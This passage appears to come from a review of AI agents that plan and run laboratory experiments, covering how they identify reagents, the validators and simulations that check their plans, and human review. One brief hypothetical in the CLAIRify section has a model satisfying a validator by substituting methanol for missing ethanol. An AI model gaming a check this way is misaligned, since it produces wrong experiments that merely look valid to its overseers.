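ChemCrow was an early attempt to leave these lookups to software. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* gives GPT-4's trouble with converting systematic names as one reason for building it. The agent had 18 tools, including two for identifiers:

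- Name2SMILES took a name or CAS number and returned a structure. It searched Chemspace, an online chemicals marketplace, then PubChem if that failed, and used OPSIN as a last resort.
- Name2CAS took a name or SMILES string and searched PubChem for the CAS number.

An agent that tries several sources is more likely to find a structure. However, two similar requests can then get their structures from different sources, which may treat salts and hydrates differently.

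For the insect repellent, ChemCrow searched the web, chose DEET, converted the name to a structure and used another tool to plan the synthesis. It then sent the procedure to RoboRXN, IBM's remotely controlled synthesis platform. RoboRXN often rejected procedures, with messages such as "not enough solvent" or "invalid purify action". A language model revised the procedure and checked it again until the platform accepted it. ChemCrow then asked the user for permission to start.

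The loop saved work because a person previously had to fix these problems. But it corrected procedures that the robot couldn't run, not procedures with the wrong compound. Its corrections could also change the chemistry. For example, doubling the solvent from 5 mL to 10 mL to meet a minimum volume would halve the concentration of everything dissolved in it. If the reaction's speed were proportional to the concentration of each of two of those compounds, it would start at a quarter of the speed.

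All four syntheses produced the expected compound, so any such changes did no serious harm.

The project also compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on a range of chemistry tasks. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow overall, but a second copy of GPT-4, used as a grader, gave higher scores to the answers from GPT-4 alone. The grader seemed to reward fluent, complete-looking answers even when their chemistry was wrong.

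### Fixing wrong identifiers with a database

*PRAXIS* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some numbers on how much a lookup helps. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write 80 structured records on biological research topics without tools, then used software to check the identifiers against public databases.

Among the 30 drug records, 13 contained errors:

- Six had the wrong number in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, or the wrong tautomer, a version of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place.
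- Four had the wrong stereochemistry, the arrangement of the atoms in space.
- Two had invalid DOIs, which identify articles, not compounds.
- One had a ChEMBL number that doesn't exist.

Not counting DOI errors, 11 of the 30 records (37%) had a problem with the compound itself. Most of these were close to correct. A wrong tautomer or mirror-image molecule is harder to catch than a nonexistent number because its structure is valid.

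When a check failed, the software searched ChEMBL for the compound's name and replaced the faulty entry. Ma and colleagues report that this fixed all 13 errors. On inspection, 12 of the repairs were acceptable, and a person had to review the other because it was unclear which tautomer was right. However, the repairs consist of 12 replaced structures or tautomers and one replaced ChEMBL number, which leaves no repair for the two DOIs.

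Still, the result is encouraging when the model has the right name but the wrong details, though it doesn't help when the name is wrong.

The model made no identifier errors in ten protein records, ten gene-editing records and ten records on large biological datasets. This suggests that compounds are harder, but with only ten records in each group, an error rate of 20% could go unnoticed.

The rule for accepting a match also affects whether a lookup finds the right substance. The software in *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) accepts a PubChem name match only if the name is identical, apart from formatting, to one of the compound's listed synonyms. This rule would distinguish methanol from ethanol, unlike the looser matching that PNNL used to score AutoLabs. The software also records the source of each structure, so a researcher who finds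 a mistake can trace other structures from the same source.

Exact matching can't resolve a name with two accepted meanings. For "copper sulfate", the agent should ask which form the user means or check the bottle.

### Copying a structure instead of rewriting it

An agent can find the right structure and then miscopy it, as one did in Crucible when it misplaced a bracket. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2025) reports how much such errors matter. Its system, ChemEAGLE, extracts reactions from the drawings in chemistry articles.

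In ChemEAGLE, image-recognition tools find the molecules and number them. The language model refers to molecules by number, and ordinary software copies the structures. Across three models, 91% to 98% of the copied structures were correct, compared with 70% to 82% of those the model wrote itself. Harder cases may explain part of this gap, since the model probably wrote structures mainly when it had nothing suitable to copy.

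In a second, more convincing comparison, Chen and colleagues gave the same tools to two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and let them assemble the answers themselves. Claude Code, the better of the two, scored 47.7% for exactly correct reactions, compared with 82.2% for ChemEAGLE. Of the agents' wrong starting materials and products, 71% to 79% were structures they had written or edited themselves. Having the right tools wasn't enough, because the agents often altered or replaced the tools' output.

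A laboratory can use the same method for reagents. The agent selects item 7 from the search results, and software passes on that item's stored identifier. The agent might still select the wrong item, but it can't misspell the identifier. Clear labels also help the agent select the right item. Using Gemini 3.7 Flash, ChemEAGLE took molecules from the wrong reaction 1.8% of the time when the numbers appeared on the drawing, and 3.4% of the time when it received them only as text with coordinates.

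In 11% of the remaining errors, the only difference was the counter-ion, the part of a salt that balances the charge of the main molecule. A chemist reading an article might not care about this, but it matters when choosing a bottle because a different counter-ion changes the molar mass and sometimes how well the compound dissolves.

An early mistake can also spread. In an example from *RxnMiner* (2026), Claude Opus 5 read a reaction table and left a chlorine atom off both the starting material and the product, which made all three entries in the table wrong. The structures were chemically possible, so a syntax check would have passed them. Comparing the starting material with the product wouldn't have revealed the error, since the same atom was missing from both.

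*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent predicted the wrong product for a reaction, then used it in every later request for molecular properties. When the results were unsatisfactory, the agent repeated similar requests instead of reconsidering the product. For this reason, the review *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking the molecule each time an agent converts it to another format.

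### When the name and the structure don't match

One way to connect a name to the right substance is to keep the name and the structure together and confirm that they agree. But asking a language model whether they agree may not work well. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, tested seven open models on 896 approved drugs. Given a SMILES string and the name of a different but similar molecule, the models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the wrong names. When choosing the right name from two options, they were correct 56.4% to 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

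The models also relied on different identifiers for different questions. Saadi and Wang gave them the structure of one drug with the name of another. The models mostly went by the name when asked to identify the drug or say what it treated, but mostly by the structure when asked whether it contained a benzene ring. An agent with the same weakness could look up the solubility of one compound and calculate the molar mass of another while treating them as the same substance.

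These models are small or medium-sized, and some are more than two years old, so stronger ones may notice more mismatches. But software can do this comparison without relying on a model's judgment. It converts the name into a structure using a database or OPSIN, calculates one InChIKey from that structure and another from the agent's SMILES string, and compares the two.

Comparing the InChIKey from the string with the one from the name would have caught both wrong strings in Crucible, as long as the agent had the right names. The string for 3-dimethylaminopyridine gives a different InChIKey from the name "4-dimethylaminopyridine", even though the two compounds have the same formula. The comparison would also catch a dimethylpiperidine string paired with the name "2,6-dimethylmorpholine".

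A mismatch can occur even when the agent has the right compound, because one source may list the free drug and another its salt, or one may omit the stereochemistry. Software can detect the difference, but someone has to decide whether it matters for the experiment.

### Finding the right sequence record

Biological reagents depend on lookups too. Before a scientist can design primers for a diagnostic test, for example, someone has to collect the right DNA or RNA sequences. In a 2026 article for Anthropic, Luebbert describes a test of how well agents do this using NCBI Virus, a public collection of virus sequences.

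The test had 120 requests covering 40 pathogens. Each request was for sequences that met conditions such as the host, the place and date of collection, and the minimum length. The research team had worked out by hand how many records each request should return.

When the agents worked alone, their average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. Newer models did much better than older ones, but the same model could give very different answers to the same question. For a request that should have returned 266 Ebola virus sequences, Claude Sonnet 4 found 106 on the first attempt, 15 on the second and 5 on the third.

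The agents usually understood what to look for. They went wrong by stopping before downloading every page of results or by applying the conditions incorrectly. Much of the website's filtering isn't available through a single programming interface, so an agent had to combine several data services and filter the results itself. Accuracy dropped when a request had more than three or four conditions.

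The team then built a tool, gget virus, that runs the whole search the same way each time. Every agent scored above 90% with it, and the best, GPT-5.5, reached 99.7%. The differences between repeated attempts mostly disappeared. The gap between models narrowed too, so a cheaper model with the tool could be a better choice than an expensive one without it.

This is strong evidence for a dedicated retrieval tool, but the team tested a tool it had built, on the kind of request the tool was designed for. The agent also has to translate the user's request into the right conditions, and if it chooses the wrong virus, the tool will retrieve the wrong sequences.

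Luebbert suggests that future agents may not need such tools, but she still sees a case for them because a fixed program is cheaper to run and easier to audit than an agent that invents a new search every time.

An incomplete set of sequences can lead to a faulty reagent even if every sequence in it is correct. For example, if the missing records include a common variant, a scientist could design primers that match every sequence in the set but fail on some patient samples.

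### From the substance to the bottle

After identifying the right substance, the agent has to find a container of it. In Emerald Cloud Lab's command language, a Model is a kind of material or equipment, such as a certain grade of acetonitrile, and an Object is a particular item, such as one bottle of that acetonitrile.

All 1,110 catalogue entries that Boiko and colleagues gave Coscientist were Models, so the agent's search for acetonitrile returned kinds of material, not individual bottles. A Model is often enough. If the experiment just needs a standard solvent, any bottle of it will do, and the laboratory can switch to a new one when the old one is empty. For a solution that a researcher made specially, the agent should specify the Object, which identifies the individual bottle.

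The two levels allow different mistakes. When selecting a Model, the agent could choose the wrong grade, or a mixture of acetonitrile and water instead of the pure solvent. When selecting an Object, it could choose a bottle that has expired or that somebody has filled with the wrong liquid.

Acetonitrile is also easy to search for, because the word is likely to appear in every relevant entry. Coscientist searched the robot's documentation by ranking text by similarity of meaning. This helps when the agent doesn't know the exact term, but it returns the closest entries even when none of them is right.

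*ChEmbed* tested a harder search of this kind, using 44,887 compound descriptions from PubChem. The search models had to find compounds by what they do, such as blocking a certain clotting factor. On average, a general-purpose model returned 20.4% of the right records in its first ten results, and a version trained on chemistry returned 33.4%. An agent can use this kind of search to explore possibilities, but once it has chosen a compound, it should search the inventory by CAS number or InChIKey.

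The inventory also needs information that chemical databases don't have. For AutoLabs's sulfuric acid stock, a good record would include:

- the substance, with its CAS number, 7664-93-9
- the concentration, 0.5 M, and the solvent, water
- the catalogue and batch numbers of the acid used to make it
- the date of preparation and the name of the person who made it
- the barcode and current position of the container

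With this record, an agent wouldn't have to guess the acid's strength from its name, and a robot could scan the barcode to confirm that it has the right container. But the record would not reveal a mistake in measuring out the acid.

### Buying a reagent

If the laboratory doesn't have the substance, someone has to buy it. ChemCrow's SMILES2Price tool checked whether a compound appeared in ZINC20, a database of purchasable molecules, and then looked up the cheapest price on Chemspace. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes no tool for placing an order. At Ginkgo, people bought the new reagents that GPT-5 suggested.

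The lowest price helps determine whether an experiment is affordable, but it isn't enough to choose a product. ChemCrow's tool returned a price for a structure, and its description doesn't mention comparing purity or pack size. The tool would also depend on the agent to supply the right salt in the SMILES string.

An agent that placed orders would need to check all three. Suppose an experiment needs 10 g of a compound, and a supplier offers these products at illustrative prices:

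| Product | Price | Cost of at least 10 g | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g, 99% pure | $20 | $200 for ten packs | Lowest price per pack, but the most expensive way to get 10 g |
| 10 g, 80% pure | $60 | $60 | Contains only 8 g of the compound |
| 25 g, 99% pure | $90 | $90 | 15 g left over |
| 10 g of the hydrochloride salt, 99% pure | $50 | $50 | A different form, with a higher molar mass |

An agent looking for the lowest price would choose the 1 g pack. An agent comparing total cost might choose the hydrochloride, which could be fine if the chemist wanted the salt and the agent recalculated the amount. The 25 g pack is probably the best choice for an experiment that needs the pure compound, but an agent wouldn't choose it from the name and structure alone.

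When an ordered bottle arrives, the person adding it to the inventory should copy the form, purity and catalogue number from the label, not from the agent's request, because the supplier may have sent a hydrate when the agent asked for the anhydrous compound.

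## Which mistakes do software checks catch before the robot moves?

Software checks are good at catching plans the robot can't carry out, such as drawing from an empty well. They also catch a wrong reagent or volume if someone has entered the correct one for comparison. They can't detect whether the user asked for the wrong mixture, or whether a bottle's contents differ from what the inventory lists.

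The simplest checks read only a program's text. Others also use the laboratory's layout, a running record of its liquids, or a list of what people have authorized.

### Sending errors back to the model

CLAIRify (2023) is an early example of a loop that many later systems use. A language model writes the experiment in a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of work. XDL, for example, is a language for chemistry with commands for adding reagents and heating. A verifier program then checks the experiment's syntax and tests it against a set of hand-written rules. It returns any mistakes to the model, which rewrites the experiment until it is valid. ChemCrow's exchange with IBM's RoboRXN platform worked in much the same way.

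According to Hsu and colleagues, the programs that CLAIRify produces also account for constraints in the laboratory. For materials, the most useful constraint is a list of the reagents on the bench. A verifier that enforces this list can reject a request for ethanol in a laboratory that has only methanol, which it would otherwise accept because "ethanol" is a valid reagent name. Even with the list, the verifier would accept methanol in a reaction that needs water, as long as both are on the bench.

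The loop also ends as soon as the program is valid. A model could satisfy the rule by replacing the missing ethanol with methanol, which would turn a harmless rejection into a wrong-substance error.

### PRISM's two sets of checks

PRISM, from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, checks the chemistry and the robot's movements separately. Its full process has seven steps:

1. One agent searches the web for a published procedure and extracts the reagents, volumes and temperatures.
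2. A planning agent assigns each reagent to a well and writes every transfer in a fixed format.
3. A critique agent looks for missing information, inconsistent volumes and wrong wells.
4. A validator agent makes corrections and sends the plan back to the critique agent.
5. A model translates the finished plan into code for the robots.
6. Argonne's control software, MADSci, checks that the code names real robots and actions and has all the required fields.
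7. A three-dimensional simulation runs the experiment and reports any collision to the model, which tries again.

A researcher then reviews the result. Steps 3 and 4 are the only automatic ones that check the reagents.

The main test was the qPCR experiment described earlier. Two test wells receive the DNA to be copied, and two control wells receive water instead. When the prompt supplied the volumes, the critique agent's instructions contained the same numbers as the planner's: 20 µL of master mix (a ready-made blend that includes the enzyme) and 5 µL each of water, two primers and DNA. The critique agent could therefore catch a mistake in copying these volumes. But if a researcher had typed 15 µL for a primer in both sets of instructions, the critique agent would have accepted it.

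Besides the volumes covered earlier, Hsu and colleagues scored whether each protocol used the correct reagents in the test and control wells. When the models were given the volumes, nine of the ten protocols had the correct reagents in both kinds of well. The other protocol, from Gemini 2.5 Flash in a team of agents, had the wrong reagents in both. When the models had to find the recipe and calculate the volumes, only one of the ten protocols had the correct reagents in both.

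| Model | Errors in a team of agents | Errors when working alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | Reagents and volumes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Volumes | Reagents and volumes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Volumes | Reagents and volumes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reagents and volumes | Reagents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reagents and volumes | Reagents |

All five models got the reagents wrong when working alone, and three got them right in a team. This suggests a separate critique agent helps, although the two arrangements also had different instructions.

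Each model had up to three rounds to correct its protocol. GPT-5 fixed its errors after two rounds when working alone. Only five of the 20 combinations of model, arrangement and prompt led to a fully correct protocol. Many of the other 15 failed at least partly on formatting or on the number of heating steps, which matter less here. Some models made their protocols worse during the corrections by changing correct steps or scaling volumes to impractical levels.

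Longer procedures caused more reagent errors. Hsu and colleagues also tried Cell Painting, which stains different parts of a cell with fluorescent dyes and needs many more additions and washes than qPCR. Models working alone often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order. The team of agents produced a consistent protocol, which a biologist approved, but no robot ran it.

### The missing primer concentration

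PRISM's qPCR recipe also shows how a concentration error could pass every automatic check. *Luna® Universal qPCR Master Mix Protocol (M3003)* (2016), the recipe from the supplier New England Biolabs, calls for 0.5 µL of each primer in a 20 µL reaction. With primer stocks at 10 µM (micromolar, or millionths of a mole per litre), the final concentration of each primer is 0.25 µM.

PRISM's reactions are 40 µL. Doubling the supplier's recipe would require 1 µL of each primer, but the instructions in *Supplementary Information for PRISM* (2026) set 5 µL as the smallest transfer the robot can make accurately. The protocol therefore uses 5 µL. To reach the supplier's concentration, the primer stock has to be weaker:

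0.25 µM × 40 µL ÷ 5 µL = 2 µM

If somebody loads the usual 10 µM stock instead, the reaction will contain 1.25 µM of each primer, five times what the supplier recommends. The prompts don't state the stock concentration. The critique agent would see the right name, the right well and 5 µL, and approve the step.

The same limit may explain some of the models' trouble with volumes. They had instructions to follow the supplier's recipe, keep the concentrations valid and avoid transfers below 5 µL. With 10 µM primer stocks, scaling up the recipe until each primer reached 5 µL would take a 200 µL reaction, but the wells hold only 100 µL. Diluting the primers first solves this, but a model that assumed the stocks were fixed would have had no good answer.

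When Argonne ran a PRISM protocol on its robots, the test wells showed strong amplification and the controls stayed at baseline. The readings were similar to those from an experiment a scientist had done by hand. The primers were evidently suitable, but that was due to whoever prepared them, since no software had checked their strength.

### A simulation without liquids

PRISM's simulation models the robots with their real shapes and joints, and reports when a plate hits something, isn't in its expected position, or is out of reach. It doesn't simulate liquids or reactions.

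Six models translated a correct qPCR plan into robot code. Five wrote code that inserted the plate without first opening the thermocycler (the machine that heats and cools the plate) or the plate reader. GPT-5 made no errors. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two attempts to pass the simulation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite needed three. In a separate test without the simulation, Sonnet reviewed its own work several times, but the protocol it declared ready would still have pushed plates into closed machines.

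In the example that *Supplementary Information for PRISM* prints in full, Sonnet's code put 40 µL of the right reagents into all four wells, then tried to move the plate into the closed thermocycler, and the simulation reported a collision. If the code had also drawn the forward primer twice and left out the reverse primer, the error message would have been the same, and the code would have passed with the wrong mixture once the collision was fixed.

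Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's protocol passed the simulation even though it lacked a step to remove the plate's seal before the final reading. A researcher noticed and told the model to add the step.

PRISM's critique agent compares each source well with the planned layout, so it can stop an agent from using a primer well as the source of DNA. It would not catch a primer stock at five times the correct concentration.

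### VERID's running record of the bench

Google's VERID, from October 2026, tracks liquids with a digital twin, a software copy of the bench that is updated as the robot works. The twin lists every plate, well and pipette tip, and the name, volume and height of the liquid in each container. Before it writes the next step, the agent can check, for example, how much liquid is left in well C3.

Before the robot moves, VERID copies the current state and runs the agent's code on the copy. It adds and subtracts the volumes, uses up tips and fast-forwards through waiting times. It rejects code that would draw from an empty well, overfill a well, run out of stock or pipette into a plate with its lid on. When the agent submits the final code, VERID checks it again against the latest state, in case something has changed.

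In one test, an internal preview version of Google's Gemini 4 had to dilute four concentrated dyes to a set concentration. It tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected this because eight tips need at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent then used seven tips to mix the dye and left the eighth dry.

This fixed the collision but caused a concentration error. In the dilutions that followed, the eighth tip's samples gave readings 28% to 47% lower than the others, so that tip appeared faulty. The agent stopped the protocol and designed a test. With eight dry tips, all the samples matched. When the agent mixed with tips 2 to 8 and left tip 1 dry, the low reading moved to tip 1. The dry tip had delivered the correct volume, and the other seven had delivered too much. Dye clinging to their inner walls had washed into the samples, adding 4.9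 µL, or about 41%, to the intended 12 µL.

VERID's simulation passed the seven-tip plan because the planned volumes were correct. The agent diagnosed the problem by measuring the dye after the robot had moved. According to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, repeating the experiment would not have revealed the cause, because the same seven tips would have been wrong each time.

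The faulty twofold dilution described earlier passed simulation for the same reason. In the simulation, each transfer carried half the dye to the next well, but on the real plate dense dye had settled at the bottom and each transfer carried about 69%. The agent suspected poor mixing when it saw the plate reader's results. A person found the full explanation by watching video from the side of the plate, which also showed tips pressed so hard against the bottom that little dye came out.

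The running record also helps when a run is interrupted. A communication failure stopped the robot while it was working on the fourth dye, and the agent resumed from that point. A system without such a record might start again and add a reagent twice.

VERID might also have helped with the overfilled plate at Ginkgo, because its record would have shown 2 µL of base buffer already in each well and a final volume of 22 µL. It would have rejected the plate automatically only if 22 µL overflowed the well or someone had set 20 µL as the limit. Like Ginkgo's schema, it would miss a half-strength stock that the record lists at full strength.

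Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announces VERID and describes using laboratory agents to find proteins that bind to cancer targets. The three published tests of VERID used only food colouring and water. They are good tests of pipetting, but they don't show how well VERID's rules for incompatible chemicals work.

### A validator that rarely had to step in

The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (May 2026) works with the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), which schedules and runs laboratory tasks. The agent reads descriptions of the available devices and tasks, then writes a protocol as structured text. EOS checks that each device exists, that no two tasks are waiting for each other, and that each value has the right unit and falls within the permitted range. EOS returns all the errors together, and the agent corrects them and resubmits the protocol.

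The 97% success rate comes from 65 trials of four colour-mixing requests, all in one of the three simulated laboratories. The agent got 63 right on the first attempt. The validator seldom had anything to correct, and the agent averaged 0.1 rounds of correction over 35 trials of the main request. Most of the success therefore came from the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the clear descriptions it received.

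The validator also missed both failures. In one, the agent skipped fetching a beaker, so the protocol mixed colours without a container. In the other, the agent left out a line of Python that the program needed to run.

EOS doesn't check Python code. That code sets up the optimizer, the program that selects the volume and strength of each colour for the next experiment. A missing line stops the program, so somebody will notice. But with a unit-conversion error, like the one that left a Ginkgo plate with only glucose and ribose, the program could keep running and send out wrong amounts that are still within the permitted range.

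Most of the agent's errors were assumptions, including the unzeroed balance mentioned earlier. In a harder test, the agent had to plan a search for the best way to purify a drug by crystallization. The laboratory's own version optimizes for yield, purity and removal of impurities. Every value in the agent's first attempt was valid, but the plan optimized only for yield, which could favour conditions that produce a lot of impure crystals.

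The agent did better when it had a tool for asking the user questions. It noticed that the request didn't say what to optimize and asked before writing the protocol. Letting the agent ask is a more promising fix than a stricter validator, because only the user knew the missing information.

One test included equipment the task didn't need, such as a centrifuge and a pH meter, and the agent ignored it in all ten trials. A similar test with unneeded reagents would better measure whether agents select the right material.

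EOS can stop a request for 500 mL when the limit is 50 mL, but it would let through a request for 20 mL of a colour at half strength when the user wanted full strength.

### Limits that people set in advance

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that can act only within limits approved by a researcher. The team used it to compare ways of making an orange dye from the compound p-toluidine. They tested six oxidant systems, the reagents that drive the reaction, at four strengths each. With four controls, this made 28 wells.

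The agent's task was to decide which wells to measure and to interpret the results. The instrument combined liquid chromatography, which separates the compounds in a sample, with mass spectrometry, which weighs their molecules (LC-MS for short). The agent never controlled it directly. Each request went through several programs:

- The agent's own software checked that the researcher had switched on agent execution and that nobody had pressed the emergency stop. It also compared the request with the approved wells, measurement method, injection volume and number of injections.
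- The laboratory's database service confirmed that the sample existed and created a record of the measurement.
- A service on the instrument's computer checked that the method was on its approved list and that the instrument was free.
- A final check looked for a failure to start.

The system refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one that the agent made before the researcher had switched on execution. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analyzing 16 results.

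The limits could, however, be changed without going through the approval process again. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record. This did no harm, and the researcher was entitled to make the change. But if a laboratory used the same design to cap the volume of a reagent, anyone able to edit the record could remove the cap without a review.

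These checks would stop an agent from measuring an unapproved well or injecting ten times the permitted volume, but not from measuring a well that contained half the oxidant on its label. The design mainly checks whether the agent is allowed to take an action, and is much less able to verify that the liquid is the right one.

### Three errors that fit the record

All of these checks, like the Pydantic schema at Ginkgo, compare a plan with information that a person or another program has declared. If that information is wrong, even a perfect check gives the wrong answer. For example, AutoLabs's sulfuric acid needed 100 µL of a 0.5 M stock to reach 0.025 M, and that volume is correct only if the stock is actually 0.5 M.

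| Error | What the robot adds | What the sample contains |
|---|---|---|
| The user types 0.25 M by mistake | 1,000 µL of the 0.5 M stock | 0.25 M sulfuric acid |
| The record says 0.5 M, but the stock is 1 M | 100 µL | 0.05 M sulfuric acid |
| The bottle contains 0.5 M hydrochloric acid | 100 µL | 0.025 M hydrochloric acid |

Every volume in the table fits in the vial, every name is in the inventory, and the arithmetic is right, so checks on these would not catch the errors. A rule capping the catalyst at 0.1 M would catch the first error, but somebody has to think of it. Catching the second and third requires checking the liquid itself.

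### Checking the liquid itself

Laboratories have several ways to do this, and each detects different errors. The examples below are illustrative.

| Check | An error it could catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan | Someone puts the pH 7 buffer where the pH 4 buffer should be | Someone fills the pH 4 bottle with pH 7 buffer |
| Weight of a measured volume | Water in place of 28% ammonia, which is about 10% lighter | Ethanol in place of methanol, which has nearly the same density |
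| Camera | A missing bottle, or a blue liquid in place of a clear one | Water in place of a clear acid |
| Absorbance (how much light the liquid absorbs) | A weak copper sulfate stock | A weak stock of a colourless salt |
| LC-MS | An organic compound with the wrong molecular mass | An isomer that the instrument doesn't separate |

Measuring absorbance would have caught the mislabeled copper sulfate stock described earlier. Absorbance is roughly proportional to concentration at these concentrations, so the reading would have been about 36% too low, which is easy to detect. Weighing would work much less well for that stock, because its density differs from that of a correct one by less than 1%. Weighing is better suited to the sulfuric acid, since 1 M acid is about 3% denser than 0.5 M acid.

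No one seems to have published a test of how often these systems detect that a labeled bottle contains the wrong liquid. The closest evidence comes from experiments that had other purposes.

In VERID's third test, an agent had to work out what was in a well using an ordinary colour camera. A robot prepared four mixtures, each containing two of four dyes in unknown amounts, and supplied the pure dyes for comparison. The agent could use one 96-well plate and a limited number of tips. A plate reader measured the true composition, and the agent received a score in which zero was perfect.

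The scores ranged from 58 to 307. The worst came from an agent whose score worsened from 247 to 307 over four rounds of experiments. It had added small amounts of concentrated dye, which were hard to pipette accurately, and the dye was too intense for the camera's red channel. A later agent that received its notes scored 58 on a new set of mixtures. Notes didn't help an agent limited to one round, whose score went from 142 to 162. With so few runs, and different mixtures each time, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the notes.

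This task was hard because the agent had to distinguish four dyes using a camera that records only red, green and blue. Blue, green and yellow were especially easy to confuse. For confirming what is in a bottle, a plate reader that measures at several wavelengths is a better choice than an agent with a camera. Both have trouble with most salts and buffers, which are colourless.

LC-MS gave more direct results in the dye-making experiment. The agent flagged two of the 28 wells as possible failed transfers and a third as a poor-quality sample, and chemists agreed with its failure assignments. The team also made a pure sample of the expected dye, which matched the main product in both chromatography and mass, strong evidence that the agent identified the product correctly.

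The results are weaker evidence that each well received the right oxidant, because Liu and colleagues tested each condition in a single well. Potassium permanganate gave by far the most product, while ammonium persulfate and hydrogen peroxide gave about 1% as much or less. If one well had received too little persulfate, its low yield would have looked like the result of a poor oxidant.

Measuring each stock once before the run could prevent hundreds of wrong mixtures, because an error in a stock affects every well that uses it. This would be faster than measuring every well for every ingredient. At Ginkgo, it could have revealed the stocks that had weakened as material settled out. Long runs would need repeat measurements, because a stock that passes can have a white solid at the bottom three days later.

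## What do people catch, and what do they miss?

People who know the chemistry and the robot can catch serious errors in an agent's calculations, but they overlook details such as stirring and caps. People without that knowledge can make the result worse. Most of this evidence comes from one small trial at PNNL. Nobody seems to have measured how often a person spots a wrong reagent in an agent's plan before the robot runs it.

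### Three non-experts and one expert

After the automated tests of AutoLabs, Panapitiya and colleagues repeated the same five experiments with people in the conversation. Three data scientists and software engineers, who knew little about chemical experiments, each worked through all five and were to answer AutoLabs' questions without correcting its mistakes. One systems engineer, an expert on Big Kahuna, could answer questions and correct anything that looked wrong.

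On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the non-experts' procedures were less accurate than the fully automated ones. In the automated runs, AutoLabs got only a stock reply telling it to use its best judgment, which apparently did less harm than an unclear answer. Panapitiya and colleagues had expected little difference, and they suggest that ambiguous answers misled the model. For example, if AutoLabs asks whether a percentage is by weight or by volume, a data scientist may have to guess, and the agent then treats the guess as fact.

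The expert improved both the steps and the amounts on most of the experiments, compared with the non-experts and with full automation. But the expert also missed several errors:

- In Experiment 3, AutoLabs left out stirring commands.
- In Experiment 4, it gave cap settings and stir rates to the wrong plates.
- In Experiment 5, it set a stir rate of zero and added an unnecessary delay.

A cap error can change a concentration, even though none of these errors is a wrong reagent. Experiment 4 heats its mixtures to 80 °C, and methanol boils at about 65 °C. If the heated vials have no caps, methanol can escape, which changes the ratio of acid to alcohol from the one the chemist planned.

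The paper lists the delay among the errors the expert missed, but it also says that AutoLabs removed an unintended delay that had disabled the vial timers when the expert asked it to. There may have been two delays, or the expert may have noticed the problem late.

The trial's expert and non-expert groups differed in their instructions as well as their expertise. The expert could correct mistakes, while the others could only answer questions. A data scientist with permission to object might have caught some of the errors, and an expert without that permission might have caught fewer.

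A trial with one expert can show that a skilled person can catch one kind of error and miss another. It can't give a detection rate, and a second engineer might have checked every stir rate and overlooked a volume. Panapitiya and colleagues say that the results don't support broad conclusions about experts.

The expert concluded that AutoLabs depends heavily on how complete the request is, and the automated runs support this. Agents left out a required cooling step about half the time when the request didn't mention it, but almost never in Experiment 4, where the request did. So the expert's knowledge may be more useful when writing the request than when reading the result.

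### The missing density

The clearest case of a person catching a wrong amount is the density error mentioned earlier, from Experiment 3, which compares eight compounds, most of them liquids, at 0.75 millimoles each. AutoLabs noted in its output table that it had left density out. The expert saw the note and asked for a new calculation, and AutoLabs then calculated a separate volume for each liquid.

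The error would have been worse than a uniform over- or underdose, because each liquid has a different density and would have been off by a different amount. The figures are illustrative and assume that the agent treated 1 mg as 1 µL.

| Compound | Mass needed | Correct volume | Volume without density | Amount delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-chlorobutane | 69 mg | 78 µL | 69 µL | 0.66 mmol |
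| 1-iodobutane | 138 mg | 85 µL | 138 µL | 1.21 mmol |

The experiment was meant to compare the iodide and the chloride at equal amounts, but the robot would have added almost twice as much of the iodide. A chemist could easily have attributed the extra product to the iodide's higher reactivity, which most textbooks would predict.

The correction required AutoLabs to report what it had left out and somebody to understand why the omission mattered. The expert thought a non-expert might overlook the note. In this trial, a non-expert who did notice it had instructions not to intervene.

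### Four points where a person can step in

A person can catch a reagent error while answering an agent's questions, reviewing its plan, approving a run or purchase, or handling the material. Different errors are visible at each of these points.

| Human check | Errors it can reveal | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about purity or concentration | Wrong form; wrong concentration | AutoLabs asked the expert about the physical state of the starting materials, but there is no reported case of an answer correcting a concentration |
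| Reviewing the plan | Wrong substance; wrong amount; missing or added component; wrong form or position, if the plan gives them | The expert had AutoLabs recalculate volumes with density |
| Approving a run or purchase | Wrong substance or form on an order; before a run, the same errors as reviewing the plan | Ginkgo's staff left out enzymes that nobody sold, which was a problem of supply more than a wrong choice |
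| Preparing and loading the material | Wrong stock or position; wrong form; wrong strength; a missing container | Ginkgo's staff found that some stocks had partly turned back into solid |

Asking a person takes little effort and can supply a fact that checking would not recover, such as whether a bottle holds 28% or 25% ammonia. But agents often assume instead of asking, and the person has to know the answer, preferably by reading the label.

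Reviewing the plan can catch the widest range of errors. AutoLabs depends on this review more than some other systems do because, according to Panapitiya and colleagues, it uses written instructions to keep the model within the robot's limits and has no formal schema to reject a bad procedure. But reviewers can only judge what the plan states, and they can't tell the acid's concentration from a step that lists only "sulfuric acid".

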